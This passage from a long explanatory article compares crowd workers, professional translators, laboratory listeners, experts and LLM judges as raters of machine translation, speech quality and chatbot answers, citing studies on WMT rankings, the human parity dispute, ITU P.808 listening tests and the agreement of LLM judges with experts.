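| Human B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5th | 3rd | 5.03 |
| WeChat | 3rd | 8th | 4th | 5.13 |
| Tencent | 4th | 6th | 5th= | 5.19 |
| OPPO | 7th | 4th | 5th= | 5.20 |
| THUNLP | 8th | 1st | 7th | 5.34 |
| DeepMind | 6th | 3rd | 8th | 5.41 |
| DiDi | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5th | 10th | 10th | 5.85 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked the human translation last of nine, while both groups of professional translators ranked the two human translations in the top two places. They disagreed less about the machine systems. The crowd workers ordered 18 of the 28 possible pairs of machine systems the same way as the professionals who marked errors, compared with 14 expected by chance.

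WMT's method may partly explain the human translation's low rank. Its raters compared each translation with another human translation and never saw the Chinese source text, so a translator who made different but equally good choices could lose marks. The crowd workers using the 0–6 scale saw the source, and they ranked the two human translations second and seventh.

The two sets of 0–6 ratings are the best evidence that the choice of raters changed the result, because the scale, the texts and the context were the same. The professionals gave each segment three ratings and the crowd gave it one, but with 2,000 segments this should have little effect on the averages. The professionals also separated the systems more clearly, giving Human A 4.34 and the best machine 4.03, while the crowd gave Human A 5.09 and THUNLP 5.11.

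For English to German, WMT's raters were researchers and translators, so comparing them with the professionals doesn't show how crowd workers rate translations. Linguists produced one of the human translations by paraphrasing an earlier translation as heavily as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten and the separate group of crowd workers ranked it fifth, but both groups of professionals ranked it third, behind the other two human translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

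The professionals didn't always agree. Among those marking errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 points and the most lenient 3.50. The two groups of professionals agreed much less about individual segments than about whole systems. Still, separate groups using different methods produced almost the same ranking, so the result didn't depend on a few people's tastes.

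Freitag and colleagues also found that most automatic metrics matched the professionals' ranking better than WMT's human scores did. A researcher who judged metrics by their agreement with the crowd's ranking could therefore have rejected one that agreed well with the professionals.

### Random error and shared bias

Quadrupling the number of independent ratings roughly halves the random error in their average, but it does not reduce any bias that most raters share, such as giving too much credit to literal or fluent translations.

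Suppose two crowds rate translation systems X and Y on a 100-point scale. X deserves to score 2 points more than Y, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. In one crowd, the errors are purely random. In the other, raters also give Y an extra 3 points because it reads more smoothly, so Y leads by 1 point on average.

| Ratings per system | Chance that X wins, random error only | Chance that X wins, with shared bias |
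|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 19% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.2% |

Paying for more ratings makes the correct ranking more likely when raters' errors are random. But if the raters share a bias that leads them to prefer the weaker translation system, more ratings give the requester a highly significant result in that system's favour.

Random clicking only shrinks one system's measured lead over another. Deliberately damaged copies of translations help catch raters who click at random, but they do little to address a shared preference for smooth text, because raters with that preference also mark down a garbled phrase. Standardising each rater's scores corrects for a rater who gives everything 10 points too many, but not for one who gives 3 extra points only to smooth translations.

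A requester can look for shared bias by having a few experts rate a sample of the same items. If the crowd's average differs from the experts' by about the same amount for every system, the bias doesn't change the ranking. If the difference is larger for one system, more crowd ratings won't correct it. Even experts need large samples to rank systems of similar quality. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing their full ranking reasonably well would take 951 professional ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

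Experts may also share preferences that other readers don't, as the trained writers did when they judged fiction. Professional translators' opinions should count for more on accuracy, because a reader who doesn't know Chinese can't tell whether the translation is accurate. Ordinary native speakers are a reasonable authority on whether the English sounds natural.

### The dispute over human parity

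Whether machine translations were rated as good as human ones depended heavily on who rated them. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan and colleagues (2018) announced that a Microsoft system had reached "human parity", meaning that its scores on a test set were not significantly different from those of human translations. Bilingual crowd workers had rated the translations by direct assessment, one sentence at a time.

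This definition makes parity easier to reach when the ratings are poor. In the example above, suppose X is a human translator and Y is a machine that is 2 points worse. With 100 ratings each and no shared bias, a test would find a significant difference only about 9% of the time, so the machine would count as having reached parity the other 91%. Careless raters or a smaller study would make that even more likely. It would be better to set the largest difference that still counts as equal, then collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger.

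Critics also objected to rating sentences in isolation. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator has to work out from earlier sentences whether to write "he", "she" or "they". If a machine picks the wrong pronoun, the sentence can still look perfect by itself. A machine may also translate the same agency's name in two ways, which a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice.

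Läubli and colleagues (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare human and machine translations, both as single sentences and as whole documents. The translators preferred the human translations more strongly when they judged whole documents. Since professionals judged both, the missing context in single sentences must have hidden some of the machine's weaknesses even from experts.

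Another 2018 reassessment, by Antonio Toral and colleagues, found that professional translators could tell the human translations from the machine ones, while crowd workers could not. Toral's group was also among those who showed that the origin of the source text matters. A Chinese sentence that was itself translated from English tends to be simpler, so translating it back into English is an easier test than translating ordinary Chinese.

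*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) combined these criticisms of the choice of raters, the context they see and the quality of the human translations used for comparison. Freitag and colleagues' results support the first two. Context alone wasn't enough, since their crowd workers could see whole documents and still failed to separate the Chinese-to-English human translations from the machine ones.

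The critics were right about the systems of 2018, but machine translation has improved a great deal since. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional linguists rated English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, seven by machines and one by a person. The human translation came third for accuracy, with 80.8 out of 100 against 83.7 for the best machine, but first for fluency, with 87.1 against 84.1. In 2020, by contrast, the human translators in Freitag and colleagues' study made fewer accuracy errors than the machines.

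The linguists took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment and marked 4.7 errors in each. WMT's original raters had taken 34 seconds and marked 0.65. The linguists' scores separated the eight translations into seven statistically distinct groups, where the original ratings for the same texts gave two. (Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose own system was one of the seven. It came fifth in overall score both times, so there's no obvious sign that they favoured it.)

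Training doesn't explain the whole difference, some of which may come from how long raters spent and how the translations were displayed. A third group of raters had good English but weren't required to have a translation degree or experience. They used almost the same method as WMT's raters, spent about 2.5 minutes per segment and found 3.3 errors in each, five times as many as the original raters. They also saw all eight translations together, which may have helped, as it helped workers rate stories.

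### Who rates translations for WMT

WMT now uses both professionals and paid crowds. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), organisations recruited the 2025 raters separately for each language pair. Microsoft supplied professional translators and linguists for English to Chinese and Japanese. Professional translators also rated English to Estonian, Icelandic and Korean, and Japanese to Chinese. Charles University in Prague used linguists, researchers and students for three pairs involving Czech, and the AI company Cohere used its own employees for Italian.

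For the remaining six pairs, Toloka AI supplied what Kocmi and colleagues call a "paid expert crowd" of bilingual native speakers of the target language who had performed well on its platform. This screening is much stricter than an approval-rate filter, but good past work on a platform doesn't show that someone has trained in translation.

Fifteen of the 16 language pairs had a human translation to compare with the machines. Grouping the published rankings by type of rater gives a striking pattern:

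| Raters | Language pairs | Human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators and linguists | 6 | 5 |
| Charles University's mixed group | 3 | 0 |
| Toloka's paid crowd | 6 | 1 |

This looks like Freitag and colleagues' result again, but the comparison isn't fair because the languages, systems and human translators all differed between the rows. The crowd's one exception was Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, a mistake any native speaker would notice. Professionals ranked the human translation well down the list for Chinese. To separate the effect of the raters, WMT would need to have both crowd workers and professionals rate the same language pair.

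WMT no longer uses damaged copies to check raters. Kocmi and colleagues say such checks cost too much and were not very reliable. Instead, all raters for a language pair complete one shared set of items, which lets the organisers estimate how strict and consistent each rater is. Two raters also score each segment.

The average correlation between raters on the shared items was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.23 for English to Chinese. Crowd workers rated the Arabic translations and professionals rated the Chinese ones. Raters agree much more when some translations are in the wrong variety of the language and others are nearly perfect than when most are good, so the higher correlation for Arabic doesn't mean that the crowd workers were better.

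Some of the ratings look rushed. The two English-to-Ukrainian raters spent about 0.3 seconds per source word, just enough time to read the English at 200 words a minute and none to read the translation, though they may already have read the same English alongside another system's output. For Serbian, a researcher who checked the ratings found made-up words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. The researcher then re-rated 40 documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still beat the human translation, but two other systems seemed to have scored too high originally.

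For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, and to show raters several translations at once. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists a findings paper whose title calls the evaluation "contrastive", the term for this kind of display. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had tested the format with professional translators working from English to Japanese. With three translations on screen, raters needed 54 seconds per segment instead of 78, and two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average instead of 20. A translation scored slightly lower when a stronger one appeared beside it, so organisers have to vary which systems appear together.

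Zouhar and colleagues' results also show that professionals can disagree about which translation is best. For English to Japanese in 2025, WMT's raters ranked the human translation first, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The professionals in Zouhar and colleagues' study rated part of the same test set and ranked Gemini above the human translation in all four versions of the display. The texts and instructions weren't identical, but a requester who hires one group of professionals shouldn't assume that another would choose the same system.

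WMT's task page lists Toloka, Microsoft and Charles University among the 2026 partners that sponsored translation or rating, but doesn't describe the raters. According to the page, many language pairs will have no human translation, and translators may produce the others by editing machine output. If a machine ranks above an edited translation, that will be weaker evidence that machines translate better than people.

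## Speech quality ratings with checks on hearing and headphones

Most people with normal hearing can tell when a voice crackles or sounds robotic, whereas fully judging a translation requires knowing two languages. Speech researchers could also check crowd ratings against an established laboratory method. When they made this comparison, Mechanical Turk workers ranked 50 kinds of damaged speech in nearly the same order as laboratory listeners had.

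Both groups produced mean opinion scores (MOS). Each listener hears one short clip at a time and rates it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the researchers average the ratings. If five listeners give a clip 4, 3, 4, 5 and 3, its score is 3.8. A system's score is the average over all its clips. Engineers developed these tests for telephone lines, and researchers now also use them for synthetic voices and software that removes background noise.

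### Listening at home

In a laboratory, everyone listens in a quiet room with known equipment. A crowd worker might have a fan running or play the clips through laptop speakers, and the requester cannot control either.

Background noise in a listener's room can bias a comparison between systems. Suppose one system leaves a faint hiss and another slightly muffles voices. The noise of a fan hides the hiss but not the muffling, so listeners with a fan running will tend to favour the first system.

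Naderi and Möller (2020), in *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test*, measured how much the room and equipment affect listeners' ability to hear differences in quality. In a laboratory, 19 people compared a nearly clean recording with noisier copies until they could barely hear a difference. On average, they needed a gap of 9.9 decibels in a silent room and 11.3 with simulated street noise. They needed 12.4 with loudspeakers and 9.3 with their own headphones. The laboratory's headphones did no better, which suggests that requesters don't need to supply equipment as long as workers wear headphones.

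### The steps of a P.808 test

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, published rules for crowd listening tests in 2018 as Recommendation P.808. The current version is ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). ITU describes crowd tests as a complement to laboratory tests. Naderi and Cutler's *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020) presented free software for running the crowd tests on Mechanical Turk.

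A worker's first HIT began with questions about their background and listening device, followed by a hearing test. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025), which reused the hearing test, describes it as six sets of three digits spoken over background noise. Workers who failed were still paid for that HIT, but the software blocked them from doing more. P.808 suggested testing workers first and inviting some of them back later, but putting the test inside the first HIT made the whole process four to five times faster.

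For the headphone check, which came next, workers typed digits that alternated between the left and right ears (Sach, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*). Someone with only one earbud in would miss half the digits, but someone using loudspeakers might hear them all. The software therefore also looked for a headset in the browser's list of audio devices. It found one in only 40% of sessions, partly because many headphones without a microphone don't appear in that list.

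To check that a worker's surroundings were quiet enough, the software played four pairs of clips that differed slightly in quality and asked which clip in each pair was better. In Naderi and Möller's version, workers could also answer that they heard no difference, and they had to get at least three pairs right to pass. An honest worker in a noisy room would tend to choose "no difference" and fail, while a worker who guessed between the two clips would pass 31% of the time.

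Each temporary pass lasted 30 minutes, since a quiet room may become noisy. Without the pass, workers would have had to listen to eight test clips for every 12 clips they rated. It cut their total working time by 40%.

Workers then rated training clips that covered the full range of quality, so they knew roughly what deserved a 1 and what deserved a 5. The software repeated this training at intervals. The Mechanical Turk workers who rated stories had no such examples.

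The clips workers rated included two kinds of hidden check. Gold clips had obviously excellent or terrible quality. Trapping clips started normally, but then a voice interrupted and told the worker to select a particular answer.

The software had separate rules for paying workers and for using their ratings. It approved a submission for payment if the worker had played every clip to the end, passed the two-ear test and followed the trapping clip's instruction. It used the ratings only if the worker had also passed the surroundings test, rated the gold clip correctly and not given every clip nearly the same score. An honest worker in noisy surroundings could therefore be paid even though their ratings were not used. P.808 calls for at least eight ratings per clip, so clips that lost ratings went to other workers.

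### Agreement with the laboratory

Naderi and Cutler tested their software on 200 English clips from an older laboratory study of telephone speech. The clips represented 50 conditions, each a different kind or degree of damage from transmission. The laboratory had collected 96 ratings per condition, and crowd workers gave about 260 usable ones. They don't say how many workers gave these ratings. To match the laboratory's number, Naderi and Cutler drew 96 of the crowd's ratings per condition at random and compared the averages with the laboratory's. They repeated this ten times.

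The average correlation with the laboratory scores was 0.954, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.923. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020) used the same software to compare noise-removal systems. It reports two runs on this set of telephone clips with mostly different workers. The rank correlation was 0.93 in the first run and 0.87 in the second, which had a tenth as many ratings.

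These correlations are high partly because the conditions differed so much in quality. Even after a simple adjustment for overall differences in how the two groups used the scale, the crowd's scores typically differed from the laboratory's by 0.21 points. If those errors are independent and roughly normal, the crowd will reverse the order of two conditions about a quarter of the time when they are 0.2 points apart in the laboratory, but almost never when they are 1 point apart.

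### The same systems on five days

To test repeatability, Naderi and Cutler had a different group of about 89 workers rate four noise-removal systems on each of five days. The table shows how much each system improved on the unprocessed noisy speech, in points on the five-point scale.

| System | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
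| Model 2 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Model 3 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Model 4 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Model 1 came first and Model 4 last every day. Models 2 and 3 each led the other on two days and tied on the third. A requester who ran the test only once would have correctly ranked Model 1 first but might have reported a difference between Models 2 and 3 that wasn't consistent across days.

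Improvements over the noisy speech were more consistent from day to day than the raw scores. Listeners on some days rated everything more strictly, and subtracting the noisy speech's score removes that difference. On a measure of agreement between days, where 1 is perfect, the raw scores reached 0.72 and the improvements 0.91.

The gold clips seem to have been a useful filter. Raw scores from submissions that passed them agreed between days at 0.71, compared with 0.06 for those that failed. Submissions that failed the surroundings test also gave less consistent scores. Part of the gap comes from group size, because only about 11% of submissions failed the default checks, and averages of fewer ratings vary more even when the raters are careful. Whether the browser listed a headset made no clear difference. Only eight submissions in the five days failed the trapping clip, possibly because workers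 had heard an example during training.

### Why the method worked

The task suited crowd workers because they had to report what they heard, which required no training in acoustics. The laboratory listeners weren't experts on sound quality either, so both groups made the same kind of judgement.

The clips were also short, and the software could check that each one had played to the end. Requesters have no similar way to check that a worker has read an 800-word story. Web searches and chatbots also gave workers little help in judging background noise such as hiss.

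Requesters could also make gold clips whose answers were hardly debatable, for example by adding loud noise to a clean recording so that it sounded worse. It is much harder to write a story that every careful reader will rate 2 out of 5 for likability.

The task may have mattered as much as the screening. Naderi and Möller compared Mechanical Turk ratings of 12 types of damaged speech with laboratory scores. Among workers who had passed the headphone, gold and trapping checks, those who also passed the strictest version of the surroundings test had a correlation of 0.98 with the laboratory, compared with 0.92 for those who failed it. The clips differed so much that even someone in a noisy room could put them in roughly the right order.

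The surroundings test was more useful for some kinds of damage. Workers who failed it scored noisy clips higher than workers who passed, presumably because noise at home covered the noise in the recording. They also scored quiet clips lower. A requester comparing two noise-removal systems would need to exclude these workers, even though their overall correlation looks good.

### Clear speech with the wrong words

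Good sound quality ratings don't show that a system has preserved the words. Some recent noise-removal systems generate new speech based on the noisy recording, and they can replace unclear sounds with different ones. Listeners in a P.808 test hear only the result, so they may not notice the change.

Sach and colleagues used P.808 to test systems from a 2025 competition in four languages. One generative system had the highest score in English, at 3.69, but placed 13th overall in the competition. For Chinese, it raised the average rating from 1.84 for the noisy recordings to 3.33. But its output matched the original speech sounds no better than the noisy recordings did, with a similarity of 0.56 against 0.59 on an automatic measure where 1 is a perfect match. Sach and colleagues recommend using a measure like this alongside listeners' ratings, because a system could change "fifteen" to "fifty"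 and still get a 5 if the speech sounded clear.

They also had trouble finding reliable raters outside English. In the first round, 82% of English submissions passed the reliability checks, compared with 63% for German, 41% for Chinese and 29% for Japanese. The software asked workers whether they were fluent, and all instructions were in the language of the test, but workers who misunderstood the instructions could still attempt it. With the same checks, collecting enough reliable ratings in another language may therefore take far more submissions.

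### Workers who read the file instead

Workers can also learn to cheat on gold questions. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, retested 26 Mechanical Turk workers whose ratings of video quality had looked suspicious. Fifteen passed the ordinary gold questions but failed when the researchers made the worse video the larger file. They had apparently been judging quality by file size, since better video usually takes up more space.

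Such workers badly distorted the results. In one test, the researchers compressed videos so lightly that viewers shouldn't have been able to see a difference, then asked for ratings from −3 (much worse than the original) to +3 (much better). With the old gold questions, the compressed videos scored −1.92, about as bad as the −1.60 with no gold questions. With new questions that workers couldn't answer from file size, the score was −0.09. The old questions hadn't screened out these workers, who answered them perfectly.

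The same study found that many workers were watching through a remote desktop, which shows the screen of a computer somewhere else. This can hide a worker's location, as a VPS does, but it also compresses the video again, so the worker rates an altered picture. Remote users missed even severe freezing, perhaps because their own connection froze too. Over six months, the researchers detected a remote desktop at least once for 68% of 1,834 workers who were supposedly in the United States. On Prolific, the figure was 3% of 3,180. The study covered only video, but a remote desktop can also alter sound, so speech tests may have had a similar problem.

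### Scores that depend on the other systems

A mean opinion score depends partly on what else the listeners hear, so it isn't an absolute measure. People tend to use the whole scale, so the worst clip in a test of excellent systems may get a 1.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with an earlier test of 187 sources of speech, mostly synthetic voices but also some human recordings. They retested only the best 93, then the best 46, 23 and 11. In the smallest test, one system scored 1.28 points lower than it had among all 187. None of the top 11 had received a rating of 1 in the original test, but several of their samples did when listeners heard only those 11.

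Tests with a narrower range of quality also found more differences among the best sources. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 best sources, only two differed significantly in the original test. In the test with 93 sources, 11 pairs did, even though it had fewer than half as many ratings per source. In each of the two smallest tests, 25 pairs did. Listeners who also have to rate terrible voices plausibly give all the good ones a 4 or 5. But the range isn't the only possible reason, because different people took the new tests and the two smallest had more ratings per source.

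Speech quality scores from different papers are very hard to compare. Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a speech system that scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in results from 2022. The tests differed in many ways, including their listeners and sentences, but the score probably fell partly because the systems it was compared with had improved.

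Including the same reference clips in every test only partly prevents scores from shifting with the mix of other clips. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an earlier experiment in which scores still shifted despite identical reference clips.

### Telling current systems apart

The five-point scale also makes excellent voices hard to tell apart, because a listener who has given one voice a 5 can't rate a better one higher. Small gaps then take many ratings to detect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, a study needs about 40 ratings per system for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.5 points, and about 1,000 for a gap of 0.1.

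Researchers can instead have listeners compare two clips, and may also ask how much better one is. *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic speech, describes such comparisons as particularly useful when ratings of individual clips may cluster at the top of the scale.

Even paired comparisons sometimes show almost no difference between systems. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) analysed comparisons of four commercial speech systems in which 15 listeners judged each pair of clips. Every system won between 49% and 51% of the votes. When the researchers randomly split each pair's listeners into two groups, the groups' majorities agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 81% for a collection of older systems. Repeating the test with new listeners would therefore often produce a different winner for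 the same two clips.

Software that predicts listeners' ratings doesn't solve this problem. UTMOSv2, one of the predictors that Asonitis and colleagues tested, picked the listeners' favourite 90% of the time for the older systems but 53% for the four commercial ones, where always choosing the longer clip did about as well. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) also found that automatic scores for strong systems fell within a range of about 2% and matched human ratings poorly.

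Other current systems are easier to separate. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) ranked speech systems in Indian languages by paired comparison and describes the ranking as reliable. Most of the systems avoided noise and invented words, so listeners' choices depended mainly on how expressive and intelligible the voices were. The four commercial systems may have been unusually close in quality.

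The question listeners answer can also change how systems rank. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) compared six commercial systems with actors playing customer-service staff. Listeners chose the synthetic voice over the actor 19% of the time when asked which sounded more human, but 36% of the time when asked which they would rather talk to. The most popular system reached 49% on the second question, close to a tie with the actors. Some systems did better on one question and some on the other.

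Each system in that study had eight voices, which differed from one another about three-quarters as much as the systems did. A system tested with only one voice could therefore rank low just because that voice was one of its less appealing ones.

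## Chatbot answers judged by crowd workers, experts and language models

Unlike listeners in a speech test, people judging a chatbot's answer have to decide whether it is true, and a false answer can read as well as a true one. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested whether crowd workers, better-educated raters and two language models would notice errors planted in chatbot answers.

### Answers with planted errors

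Wu and Aji chose 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 12 answers to each, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three had factual errors of increasing seriousness, and two imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and the other with grammatical mistakes. The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

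Pairing all the versions in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. The crowd workers were 377 people in the US on Mechanical Turk, each with more than 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They could pick a winner or declare a tie, but had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. The wait prevents instant clicking, but it is shorter than the roughly 50 seconds it takes to read two 100-word answers at 240 words a minute.

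Twenty "expert" raters judged 200 of the comparisons. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were educated readers more than specialists in the subjects they judged. The two LLM judges were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1, which are both long out of date.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as half:

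expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The table applies this formula to their ratings. It gives the expected score of the correct 100-word answer against five others.

| The other answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 82% | 75% |
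| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

Crowd workers penalised short answers more than answers with major factual errors. Their ratings imply that a 100-word answer full of major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer, with an expected score of 58%. The experts penalised major errors most and barely penalised a small error or bad English. The language models penalised nearly everything, and penalised bad grammar about as heavily as dangerous advice. GPT-4 also rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones.

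The experts' ratings are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. That is too few for the ratings to spread fully from the starting value of 1,000, so the table probably understates how strongly the experts preferred some versions to others.

Cohen's kappa was 0.08 between the crowd and the experts, 0.11 between the crowd and GPT-4, and 0.51 between the two models. Some workers may have secretly consulted chatbots, but probably few copied GPT-4's choices, since the crowd's agreement with GPT-4 was so low.

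A worker might notice an error and still prefer the longer answer because it is more helpful. Wu and Aji therefore repeated the study with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowd rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955, almost a tie. The experts rated them 1,040 and 787. GPT-4 improved with the separate questions and now rated short correct answers well above long ones with several minor errors.

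Wu and Aji titled this part of their paper "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" That is a broad conclusion to draw from 40 questions on one platform. The workers were also selected mainly by approval history, which had hardly helped with summaries either. But the results are strong evidence that workers selected this way don't check facts on their own.

### Answers written from retrieved documents

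Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about crowds. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents relevant to a question and writes an answer from them. Their collection, CrowdRAG-25, covers 301 topics from a 2024 evaluation of such systems. For each topic, people wrote three answers (a bulleted list, an essay and a news article) and GPT-4o wrote three more from the same documents, giving 903 human and 903 model answers in total.

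The researchers hired the 34 human writers through Upwork after a profile review and a paid trial. They also replayed the writing of every answer to look for signs of chatbot use, and had 86 answers written again because of spam or suspected use of writing tools.

A separate group of 420 workers on Prolific compared answers on 65 of the topics. They spoke English as their main language, lived in countries where it is an official language, had approval rates above 99%, and had completed at least 500 tasks. Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven questions, giving 47,320 judgments. The researchers rejected any set of 15 pairs that took less than ten minutes.

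They then tried to improve agreement by using MACE, the statistical filter from the summary study, to remove roughly the worst quarter of workers. Next, they set aside the fifth of pairs on which the crowd had mostly failed to reach a majority. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha at each stage.

| Which answer... | All judgments | Weakest workers removed | Unclear pairs also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
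| better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| has a more consistent style? | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| looks at more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| explains things in more detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| is clearer about how views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Some of this improvement is automatic, as it was with the summary ratings, and dropping the pairs workers disagreed on adds to it. But the filter alone doesn't guarantee high agreement. When workers rated 47 answers one at a time on a four-point scale, average alpha was 0.21 after weak workers were removed in the same way, compared with 0.41 for pairs. Showing two answers together seems to have helped, as it did with stories.

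Gienapp and colleagues conclude that crowd judgments are reliable when the requester controls for workers' competence. They also consider the judgments valid, but the evidence for that is thinner. Three of the researchers judged 30 of the pairs that had divided the crowd and barely agreed with one another (average alpha 0.03). This suggests that those pairs were hard for everyone, but it doesn't establish that the crowd judged the other pairs correctly.

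The study also left out factual correctness, because judging it would have meant comparing each answer closely with its sources. So it doesn't contradict Wu and Aji. Crowd workers may be able to tell which answer covers more and still miss a factual error in one of them, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee.

GPT-4o judged some of the same pairs, and its agreement with the crowd's corrected majority was close to zero (alphas from 0.00 to 0.16). Gienapp and colleagues took this as a failure of the LLM judge. However, they tested only one model, with simple instructions, and that model had written half the answers. Low agreement is also evidence against the judge only to the extent that the crowd was right.

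### The case for LLM judges

The crowd judgments for CrowdRAG-25 cost $3,673 in total, including fees, tax and pilot studies, or about 8 cents each. GPT-4o's judgments cost 0.4 cents each. A crowd label needs several judgments, and five workers' votes on one question cost about 39 cents.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges that cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026 (a token is a word or part of one). If a comparison of two answers takes 1,000 input tokens, 1,000 comparisons would cost $5 with the most expensive of these models, plus a little more for its written verdicts.

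LLM judges are also fast. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from them in five weeks. The Prolific workers took 100 seconds per pair, although they answered seven questions each time. At that pace, one person working full-time would need more than seven years to judge as many pairs.

On several tasks, LLM judges now agree with experts more closely than crowd workers do. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another responds. Crowd workers, three experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same 21 questions about the responses, such as whether the person responding had dismissed the other's feelings.

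The median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the model and the experts' median rating, and only 0.33 between the crowd and that median rating. (A median of three ratings is easier to match than one person's, so the 0.60 doesn't mean the model was better than an expert.) The crowd was also more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one set of conversations, at least one crowd worker found a response validating or understanding in 48% of the cases where the experts found it dismissive.

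*What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports similar results for emotional support from chatbots. Kappas between two LLM judges' ratings and the average of two experts' ratings ranged from 0.63 to 0.72.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same pattern with political science texts. They took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and sorted them, for example by whether they contained negative campaigning. The three researchers, all doctoral students, worked independently and followed the same written rules as 13 language models. In the seven studies where people agreed most, average alpha was 0.61 between the researchers, and 0.47 to 0.64 between the researchers and each model except the oldest. When 165 workers from CloudResearch Connect sorted 20 texts each, they agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

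Better instructions may narrow that gap. In one of the 14 studies, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised agreement among the three researchers from 0.27 to 0.64. A requester who sees low agreement should therefore check the question before replacing the raters.

### Why agreement with experts is not enough

Kumar and colleagues also collected ratings from some of the people who had asked for support. On six of nine questions, crowd workers agreed with these people more than the experts did, with a median kappa on those six of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. The researchers warn that this may simply be because both groups rate generously. But if the aim is to find out whether a reply makes people feel understood, the recipient's opinion should count for a lot, and an LLM judge that copies experts would be a poor substitute.

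Repeatable verdicts can also be biased. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again (reliability above 0.95) but strongly favoured answers in one position. They showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position half the time, but Qwen picked one position about 69% of the time. The best judges had almost no such bias, and averaging over both orders cancels it out for the rest.

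Simple agreement can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers with expert comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, since the 85% excludes pairs that people called equal. If there were no ties and people chose each answer equally often, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.70.

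#### Length

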